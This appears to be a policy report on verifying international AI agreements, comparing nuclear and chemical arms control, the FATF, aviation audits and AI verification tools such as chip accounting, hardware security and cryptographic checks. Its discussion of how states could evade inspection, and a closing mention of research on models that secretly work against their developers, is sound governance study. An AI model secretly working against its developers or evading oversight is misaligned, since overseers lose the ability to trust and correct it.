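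Very small explosions are harder to detect. In 2019 the head of an American intelligence agency said Russia had probably carried out nuclear tests that broke the ban. Russia denied it, and the network could not settle the matter because distant stations might not detect an explosion of a few tonnes or less.

The test-ban treaty's monitoring network is credible largely because of how it shares data. Every signatory can get the raw measurements as well as the analysis, so a government that distrusts the staff in Vienna can have its own scientists do the calculations. The staff describe an event but leave governments to judge whether it was a nuclear test.

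The test-ban treaty's monitoring network has operated for years without the treaty in force because the signatories set up a commission in 1996 to build it and agreed to pay for it. The treaty can enter into force only after ratification by the 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Nearly 180 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44 are not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

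The rule was meant to reassure states that they would not give up testing while a rival continued. In practice, it lets any of the 44 states block the treaty for everyone else. One of them is North Korea, the only country that has tested a nuclear weapon this century.

Nobody can use the test-ban treaty's right to inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Even then, an inspection would need approval from 30 of the 51 members of a council, so 22 members could block one by withholding their votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. The founders of an AI body would have to choose between these two kinds of rule, and the second makes it much harder for a suspect's allies to block an inspection.

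### When proof of compliance is dangerous

Rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save both of them money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can also help a rival attack it. For example, an inspector who visits an airbase to look for banned missiles also learns how well the base is guarded.

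In one model, a state might arm in secret while another state watches it. A deal must let the watching state detect cheating reliably enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal.

The first requirement depends on five quantities. In any period, a secret weapons effort costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding. Success is worth G to the cheat, and cannot stay secret. If the effort has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability τ. A state caught either way loses the rewards of the deal, which are worth at most S. If we leave out the model's discount for future gains, cheating does not pay when:

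[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 12. The right side is then 0.2 × 50 − 1, or 9, so the part in brackets must be at least 9/12, or 0.75, which requires a τ of about 0.69. If satellites alone detect cheating with a probability of 0.4, the two states need inspections as well. If inspections that raise τ above 0.6 would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. If inspections revealed that much only once τ reached 0.8, any τ between 0.69 and 0.8 would work.

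Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how poorly supplied its own forces were. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards.

In Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security service that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Iraq had in fact suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it hoped to restart them later.

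The third period is the Cold War. In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. When talks resumed in 1985, negotiators made the treaty possible by narrowing the resident inspections to one factory and designing a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

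Another explanation is that many governments do not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical questions about verification matter only once both sides are open to an agreement in principle. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies, because better sensors can help when a government fears exposure but not when it simply wants the weapon.

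### How well the argument fits

The missile treaties fit Coe and Vaynman's argument well, partly because they used the INF Treaty as evidence for it. New START's collapse also fits, because inspections that had seemed safe in 2011 looked dangerous in wartime. When President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. Even so, these treaties show that two rivals can trust each other's declarations for years without an international inspectorate, provided that each can send its own inspectors to check them.

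The chemical convention fits only partly. Most inspections take place in civilian factories, which hold few military secrets, and managed access protects many of those. But members seem to have avoided challenge inspections mainly because they feared embarrassment or retaliation rather than attack. Assad's government, for its part, was hiding weapons rather than protecting legitimate defences. Its case shows that inspectors with a strong mandate can establish that a declaration is false, but still need the host's cooperation to find the weapons and other governments to act.

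The American objections to the biological protocol closely match the argument. Inspections would have had to be very intrusive to catch a small programme, and more intrusive inspections would have exposed more secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this difficulty for technologies with both civilian and military uses. However, many of the secrets at stake were commercial, which Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover. The model also implies that states will not make a deal they cannot check, yet they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining the ban. The convention has wide political acceptance, but its members have no trusted way to settle an accusation.

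The test ban is the worst fit for the argument that states agree more easily when monitoring reveals little else about their defences. Its sensors detect explosions and not much more, so agreement should have been easy. The argument helps to explain why the United States, Russia and China all host monitoring stations, but not why none of the three is now bound by the treaty. The wish to keep the option of testing explains that better. The monitoring network has earned technical credibility without inspections or a treaty in force, but it relies on large explosions sending signals across borders, which AI training runs do not do.

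These four treaties are well known and differ in useful ways, but they are not a random sample. All four were signed, so they leave out negotiations that failed early, where fear of exposure may have mattered most. Coe and Vaynman also picked their cases, although they looked for variety in period and type of weapon. The cases can show that an arrangement is possible and how it might fail, but not how often it would succeed for AI.

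## What could inspectors check about AI?

A computation leaves very little behind for inspectors to find, whereas a nuclear test shakes the ground and enriched uranium leaves particles on walls. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools. AI inspectors would need those tools, many of which are still prototypes, as well as company records and employees who are willing to talk.

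### Claims and evidence

Negotiators would first have to turn a general aim, such as preventing dangerous models, into claims that someone can check.

| Claim | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The country has only the chips it declared, in the places it declared | Sales records, counts by inspectors, cameras, signals from the chips | Chips sold before the agreement |
| A declared training run stayed below the limit | Records of chip use, power readings, repeats of parts of the run | Imprecise measurements |
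| Nobody carried out an undeclared run | Accounts of all the work in large data centres, and a search for hidden chips | It covers the whole country |
| The developer did the required safety tests | Repeats of the tests on the same model | A weak test proves little |
| The model in use is the one that passed | A digital fingerprint of the model, repeats of some of its answers | Developers update models often |

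The first evidence is usually a declaration by the developer. The EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that such reports do not replace outside checks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each declared computation happened as described, and that its model, data and code obey the rules. They must also confirm that declared data centres ran no other large computations, and that no undeclared data centres exist.

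A government that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system has only about a 30 per cent chance of catching a government that cheats.

### The size of a training run

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer has 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second:

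10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.89 million chip-days

2.89 million ÷ 30,000 chips = about 96 days

That speed is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training. Nvidia rates its newer B200 at about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If each chip sustains 40 per cent of that, or 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the run takes about 1.29 million chip-days, or 43 days on 30,000 chips. The B200 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation.

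Better algorithms weaken the limit further. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations will take an eighth as many after three years.

| | Older chip | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Days for the original run on 30,000 chips | 96 | 43 |
| Days for an equally able model three years later | 12 | 5 |
| Chips needed to train that later model in 96 days | 3,750 | 1,670 |

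If the limit stays at 10<sup>26</sup>, the later run is legal and nobody has to report it. If members lower the limit to an eighth of that, inspectors have to watch sites with fewer than 2,000 chips, which are much more numerous.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should cover the newest and most capable models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Members could gain more time by limiting chip production, though at a high economic cost.

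### Accounting for chip time

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors account for chips' working time much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. A data centre with 30,000 chips supplies about 11 million chip-days a year. The operator would declare which jobs used them, and inspectors would compare the total with power readings and other measurements.

If those measurements can be wrong by 5 per cent, about 550,000 chip-days could go undetected each year. On the older chips, that is enough for a fifth of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Across ten such data centres, the undetected time would be enough for almost two runs, provided the developer could link the sites. Inspectors would therefore need either more precise measurements or a lower limit on what each site may leave unexplained.

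Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared jobs were real. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors could choose some of these copies at random, repeat the next stretch of training on their own chips and check whether they get nearly the same result. They could use a formula like the one for nuclear containers to decide how many stretches to repeat. But researchers have found ways to fake records of training that never happened, so inspectors would need to run other tests too.

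### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, three of which rely on equipment and three on people. Each of these layers, as they call them, could in principle cover the whole agreement without the others.

| Layer | Readiness | Cost in secrecy | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | On sale in limited forms, but probably not secure against a determined state | Chip designers may have to reveal their designs | Stronger features, and a way to confirm that a chip matches its design |
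| Devices that sample traffic between chips | Small pilots | A dishonest device could steal models or data | Suitable devices, and software that compares traffic with the declared job |
| Power and heat sensors, with repeats of some work | Sensors are simple, but the analysis is unfinished | Low for the sensors, high for the repeats unless a secure site does them | Better estimates of the power each job needs, and tests for faked records |
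| Whistleblower programmes | Could start quickly | Employees may reveal more than the breach | Protection against retaliation by governments |
| Interviews with staff | Could start quickly | Questions may stray into trade secrets | An agreed list of narrow questions |
| National intelligence | Already in use | High, since the target does not consent | Ways to share findings that other states can check |

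**Chip security** would give the most direct view of a computation. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. A chip with both features could sign a certificate that records which code and data produced a model.

Such features have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

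Rivals also have little reason to trust each other's suppliers. China would have to believe that American chips contain no hidden functions. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Some proposals go further and would make chips block forbidden jobs. That would prevent breaches as well as detect them, but whoever controlled the blocking mechanism could shut down another country's AI industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger.

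**Separate devices** avoid some of these problems, because both sides can agree on a simple design and examine it. A device on the network would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange. The most useful connections to monitor are often built into the same package as the chips, so reaching them may require new hardware. Encryption would also hide the traffic unless the operator shared the key.

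Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install some separate devices in "as little as several months" of focused work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one kind of secure processor that engineers could fit to existing chips. The shorter estimate seems optimistic for anything more than a simple device, because Baker and colleagues list many unsolved technical problems.

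Power sensors are easier to install. A large undeclared job might make the declared work seem too slow, or push power use above what the declared work needs. The most precise monitoring might require a sensor on every chip, or millions of sensors in total. One sensor per rack of computers would be cheaper but would miss more.

**People** are the quickest source of evidence because many of them work on a large model. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Rules designed to expose company fraud would probably be too weak, because an engineer who reported a secret military project to foreign inspectors might still face a treason charge.

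A small, carefully chosen team would also leave few potential witnesses. That number will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people will still build the data centres and run the companies.

Several imperfect layers of verification can work well together. If three layers each catch a breach half the time and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But the failures may well be related, since a government that can frighten staff into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblower programmes, and one faulty chip design could affect thousands of sites.

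### Access as a substitute for technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could often make up for immature technology by letting inspectors in. In their example, chips would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly where each chip was. This requires a secret key inside each chip that nobody can extract. Inspectors could instead go to the data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave.

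Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer might spread its work over many ordinary-looking buildings. This method cannot easily account for chips sold before the agreement. Inspectors would have to trace those through old sales records and then look for them.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but a chatbot's answers are only text, which takes little data to send. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. The chips could still answer customers' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

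Inspectors can check such a limit without seeing any code, so it exposes few secrets. Engineers could probably introduce it with small changes to existing equipment. It suits data centres that only serve customers, but would be useless in one where the developer is allowed to train large models.

Other kinds of access are harder to accept. Inspectors can judge a computing job from its power use more reliably if they briefly see the code, but that code may be among a company's most valuable secrets. Visits to a military data centre could also expose weaknesses in its defences, the danger Coe and Vaynman identified in older arms treaties. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI computers away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors need not go near it.

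Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024 still needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart were hopeful anyway because they assumed leaders would badly want an agreement. Their optimism about the engineering is reasonable, but a government that refuses to share technical data may refuse visits by inspectors for the same reasons.

### Checking data without revealing it

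Harack and colleagues tested their proposals against four pessimistic assumptions:

- developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
- a treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where verification would improve only from "very limited" to "limited". They also find that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to check.

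Their plan for data centres uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from a much larger set of data. The string does not reveal the data, but a change to even one number would produce a different string. The check would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer's chips or network equipment produce commitments for the code, the data and the resulting model.
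2. The developer later takes the full data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match, the developer has not substituted a more innocent run.
4. The computers apply the other side's tests, and only a short result leaves the building, such as "below the limit".

The same method could show which model a company is using. If the strings from its customer service match those from the model that passed the safety tests, the two models are identical. Inspectors would not need a copy of either model.

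Supporters believe this could remove the usual conflict between openness and security. An article in Lawfare argues that it would let the United States and China check compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets. Harack and colleagues write more cautiously that no real system will protect secrets perfectly.

Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre of this kind. Each side would need to believe that the other had not tampered with the building or its chips, and that a supposed safety test was not a way to steal the model. Limiting the test result to a few characters makes theft harder. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a verification system for rival states, which engineers could add to existing data centres. Cankaya published the paper as a draft so that specialists could point out its mistakes.

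Secure computers can prove that a test took place, but the test may still be a poor one. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing models too immature to establish many of the properties that governments care about. A treaty that required only a particular test would be easier to verify than one that required a safe model, but it might protect people less.

### Work between rivals

On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of 12 Chinese and Western authors, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the ordinary meaning of these terms, oversight includes inspections and interviews, proof includes cryptographic certificates, and infrastructure includes monitoring equipment in chips and data centres.

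The paper describes the approaches as complementary and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. It does not commit either government to anything, but it gives researchers in both countries a shared list of methods to test, including some that do not require better chips.

Other Chinese researchers have also argued for technical checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes tamper-evident records of which model a company ran and what the model did. Dong says modern cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the model or its data. The proposal is close to the American ones, which suggests that the two countries' experts disagree less about methods than their governments do about inspections.

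Developing the equipment together could make both sides more willing to trust it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. This let both countries try out their methods before relying on them in a treaty.

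In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, then recommended that the government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Some companies are already testing verification equipment. Amodo, a British engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm attaches network devices to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' calculations. Lucid Computing is testing verification mechanisms on racks of H100s. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the mechanisms, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

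Amodo has a commercial interest in this technology succeeding, so the published failures may be the more useful evidence. The pilots are also very small. A rack holds dozens of chips, while the training run in the earlier example used 30,000. Results from one rack can show that a method works, but not that inspectors could install thousands of devices in a rival's data centres and keep them secure.

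### Which nuclear tools carry over?

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess countries and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She judged the counterparts by how complex they would be, whether they need cooperation between states, who would want them and how soon they could start. The first three rows below cover the three she discusses at length. The other rows cover possible AI counterparts to nuclear methods from Section 6, with evidence mostly from Baker and colleagues.

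| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Database of model releases, research, company disclosures and chip shipments | Yes, and soon |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra reports by developers on compute, incidents and outside tests | Partly, if companies agree |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the chips and other equipment in a data centre | Not until a body can demand it |
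| Checks of a plant's design | Visits during construction to look for hidden rooms | Yes, with access |
| Seals and cameras | Seals and cameras on servers | Yes for chips, no for model files |
| Measurement of randomly chosen containers | Repeats of randomly chosen parts of a computation | Partly, with secure computers |
| Yearly balance of nuclear material | Accounts of chip time | Partly, with larger errors |
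| Satellite images | Images of buildings, cooling and power lines | Partly, since they do not show the computations |
| Cloth samples from surfaces | None | No |

Krawec considers the public database the most practical tool because researchers could build one without permission from any state or company. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and updates twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the mistakes. A similar database about AI would miss whatever companies keep secret, but it could reveal contradictions, such as a country buying far more cooling equipment than its declared chips need.

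Voluntary reporting gets a middling score. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could persuade them to publish more, but it could also encourage them to publish just enough to avoid a law.

Inventory lists score low because no international body has the authority to demand a list of chips, even though chips are easier to count than plutonium stuck in a pipe.

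Krawec would mainly borrow the IAEA's practice of comparing states' reports with its own inspection findings and information from elsewhere. AI inspectors could likewise compare a company's chip list with the manufacturer's sales records and with what they find in the building. She suggests that the Global Partnership on AI could host research on verification. That would be a quick way to begin, but China is not a member, so a joint US–Chinese project would need another host or a special arrangement.

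AI inspectors have no equivalent to the cloth samples that nuclear inspectors take, which is a serious limitation. At Dair Alzour, a single particle could contradict Syria's account months after Israel had destroyed the building. An inspector who reaches a data centre after its operator has erased the records may find only ordinary chips.

### Copies, companies and soldiers

Nuclear material that someone moves is missing from where it was, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave both the original and the seal on its server intact. Supporters of verification reply that a copy is of limited use without chips to run it on, and that a large service needs many chips. Scher and Thiergart also suggest strong security to keep a model inside one data centre, where inspectors could watch its use. Neither the need for chips nor this security does much to stop a small group from using one stolen copy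 for a dangerous purpose.

Treaties bind states, but private companies develop most frontier models, so a government would need laws that let it take responsibility for its developers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's SB 53 lets frontier developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence and lets public bodies check their claims. A national law like this could supply much of what an international inspectorate needs. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they may seem, since chemical companies have accepted inspectors under managed access for decades.

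When a company breaks the rules, other governments will also want to know whether the company's own government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their territory and cloud providers to report breaches on their equipment. A state that reported a breach promptly would look less guilty than one that said nothing until foreign inspectors found it.

Military use is the hardest problem for inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a technology with both civilian and military uses can still be controlled, depending on how the overlap affects the information that states must share. They consider two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how far the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and civilian economy.

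Vaynman and Volpe contrast battleships, which look nothing like cargo ships, with military drones that look the same as civilian ones. If an observer cannot distinguish military from civilian uses at a distance, inspectors must look more closely to detect a breach. If the technology is also widely integrated into a country's defences and industry, closer inspection reveals more about both. When both conditions hold, states are least likely to find a level of inspection that catches cheating without exposing too much.

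Frontier AI is hard to inspect for two reasons. The same chips can train a customer-service model or one that plans air strikes, and the two training runs look much alike from outside the building. Companies and armed forces are also adopting AI for many purposes at once.

One reply is that inspectors need not distinguish military from civilian uses if a rule covers every large training run. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, would apply to both an army and a chatbot company. This works only if governments also open their military data centres to inspectors. If those are exempt, a company could move a forbidden run to a military site, which inspectors would have no right to enter.

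The other reply is that computers in a neutral data centre could test a military model without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for the most secretive users so that it could cover such models. If it works for an intelligence agency, it should also satisfy a company. But it would have to resist the world's best-funded spies, and today's chip security probably would not stop them.

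None of these mechanisms can control models that developers have already published. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the largest models took tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, but that someone could modify and run a published one on ordinary hardware for thousands of dollars. Inspectors cannot recall the copies, and watching every powerful home computer would be extremely intrusive. A treaty could still require tests before developers publish new models. For those already published, governments would have to rely on defences, such as fixing weaknesses in software before attackers find them.

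## Can a body be credible without inspectors or binding powers?

Inspecting AI properly would require equipment that still exists only as prototypes and access that governments may refuse. Many international bodies work without inspectors or the power to punish, and AI bodies will have to do the same for at least some years. How much they can achieve depends partly on why states keep their agreements.

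### Two explanations of compliance

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states usually mean to keep their agreements. The paper concedes that this can't be proved, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But it considers the assumption reasonable because governments consent only to treaties that broadly suit them, and because officials tend to follow an existing rule rather than take the trouble to decide each time whether to break it.

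Chayes and Chayes take what political scientists call the managerial view, that most treaty breaches are not calculated. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the staff or money to carry it out, or its economy may have changed since it signed. The remedies are technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and transparency, which also deters the occasional deliberate cheat. Chayes and Chayes have little faith in sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

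Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is high but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. States without a means of enforcement may choose treaties that are easy to comply with. They compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district, which rehearse three-quarters less than they used to, make about as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that has made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals do not matter, but her district's orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play. Downs and colleagues think most treaties are shallow and change little of what their members do.

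Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting. In one model, two states each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if a state that cheats can expect two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty.

A simpler calculation follows the same reasoning. Suppose an agreement is worth b a year to a member, cheating for a year brings an extra g, and the other side responds by suspending the agreement for T years. If the member values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's, cheating does not pay when:

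g ≤ b(0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.95<sup>T</sup>)

If b is 10 and g is 18, a cheat loses 18.5 from a two-year suspension, which is just enough to deter cheating. A stricter agreement might double b to 20 but raise g to 100, and the suspension would then have to last at least six years. The terms in brackets never add up to more than 19, so with b at 20, no suspension would be long enough if g were above 380. This all assumes that the other side notices the cheating.

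High compliance fits both explanations, so counting breaches will not settle the dispute. Researchers could learn more by comparing agreements that demand equally large changes, some with penalties and some without. If members complied equally well with both kinds, the result would favour Chayes and Chayes. Researchers could also check whether breaches ended after a government received help or after it faced a threat, and whether they were most common among weak states and under vague rules.

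Evidence from the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution doesn't fit the managerial view, though this is only one treaty. Its wording was clear, its members had enough time to prepare, and those with more political capacity complied no better than the rest. Compliance doesn't guarantee results either. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

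Managerial remedies would suit most governments' difficulties with AI, since few have staff who can test a frontier model. The United States and China have many such staff, so if either broke a limit on training runs, it could hardly blame a shortage of engineers. It might fairly complain, however, that the limit defined a computing operation too vaguely.

### Money laundering and the banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also works to stop the funding of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, but its standards reach more than 200 countries and territories through nine regional bodies.

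The FATF relies on peer review. Officials from several countries study another country's laws, then visit for about two weeks to interview police, regulators and banks. They rate the laws against 40 recommendations and separately rate how well the system works in practice against 11 goals. Members discuss the report before the FATF publishes it. The reviewers do similar jobs at home, so they are harder to mislead than someone who only reads a questionnaire.

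A country with poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on the grey list, which is for countries that have agreed to a reform plan. The most serious cases go on the black list. Iran and North Korea have been on it for years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022.

Both lists affect countries that have no say in the FATF, because banks everywhere read them. A bank in Frankfurt may ask more questions about payments from a grey-listed country, charge more for them or stop handling them. The FATF calls on governments to make banks take extra care with countries on the black list. The FATF's first list, in June 2000, named 15 non-member countries and territories, including Russia. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003.

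The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely than others to outlaw the financing of terrorism in line with the FATF's standard, especially if they depended on international finance. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Other researchers have found much smaller effects or none. The effect of listing is hard to isolate because countries tend to be listed when investors also have other reasons to leave.

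Morse's result fits the explanation of Downs and colleagues better than that of Chayes and Chayes, since governments changed their laws when delay became expensive. But grey-listed countries also get a detailed plan and technical help, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Laws are also easier to change than practice. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that many still struggled to make them work.

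The FATF's standards have had serious side effects. Banks have closed the accounts of charities, and of firms that migrants use to send money home, because checking such customers can cost more than they bring in. Turkey presented a December 2020 law as a response to the FATF, but critics saw it as a way to control campaign groups. The FATF began to study these problems in 2021 and rewrote its recommendation on charities in 2023.

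Powerful countries have less to fear from being listed by the FATF, because a listing requires consensus and banks can avoid a small economy much more easily than the American one. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the country's overall results kept it off the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, but turned down Ukrainian requests to blacklist it.

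### Audits of aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments and leaves them to supervise airlines. Its auditors check whether a state has the laws, trained inspectors and procedures it needs to license pilots, certify airlines and investigate accidents. The government answers a long list of standard questions, and the auditors check the answers, often during a visit. Each state gets a percentage score, and the world average is roughly 70%.

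These audits began in 1996 as a voluntary, confidential scheme, and members made them compulsory from 1999. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that the organisation would name any state that had not consented to publication of its audit results by March 2008, and nearly all states consented. Probably few states would have accepted public audits in 1996.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aircraft, but its founding treaty lets member states keep out aircraft by refusing to recognise certificates and licences that fall below minimum international standards. An audit in early 2015 found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines,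 and ICAO lifted its warning about Thailand in October 2017.

A country can score well in an audit and still make unsound decisions. The United States scored well above average, but its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI body could similarly audit whether governments can supervise their developers. The auditors would study laws, budgets and staff without needing to see any models, so the audits would expose few secrets but could not show whether a particular model was dangerous.

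### Reports that nobody checks

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, launched under Japan's presidency in 2023, requires much less. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework that lets developers describe how they follow the code.

The framework has seven parts, in which organisations describe how they identify and test for risks, protect their systems, inform the public, handle incidents, label AI-generated content, support safety research and contribute to wider social goals. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, but no Chinese developers.

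The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Its analysis of the first round found that organisations combined technical tests with human judgement, and that large technology companies tended to use more advanced methods, such as having teams deliberately attack a model. Labelling of AI-generated content was much less developed outside the biggest firms. Organisations chose what to tell the OECD and in how much detail, so a short answer might mean that a safeguard was weak or that the organisation was limiting what it disclosed for legal reasons.

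The Hiroshima framework illustrates Downs and colleagues' orchestra problem. The large developers already had most of the policies recommended in the code, so their participation is weak evidence that they would accept a burdensome rule. The same is true of much of the Paris Declaration. Companies' public answers still have some use, because journalists and former employees can compare them with what the companies do.

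### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have traditionally seen a model shortly before its release, on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

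For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They also let METR read the models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while it works on a problem.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require redactions.

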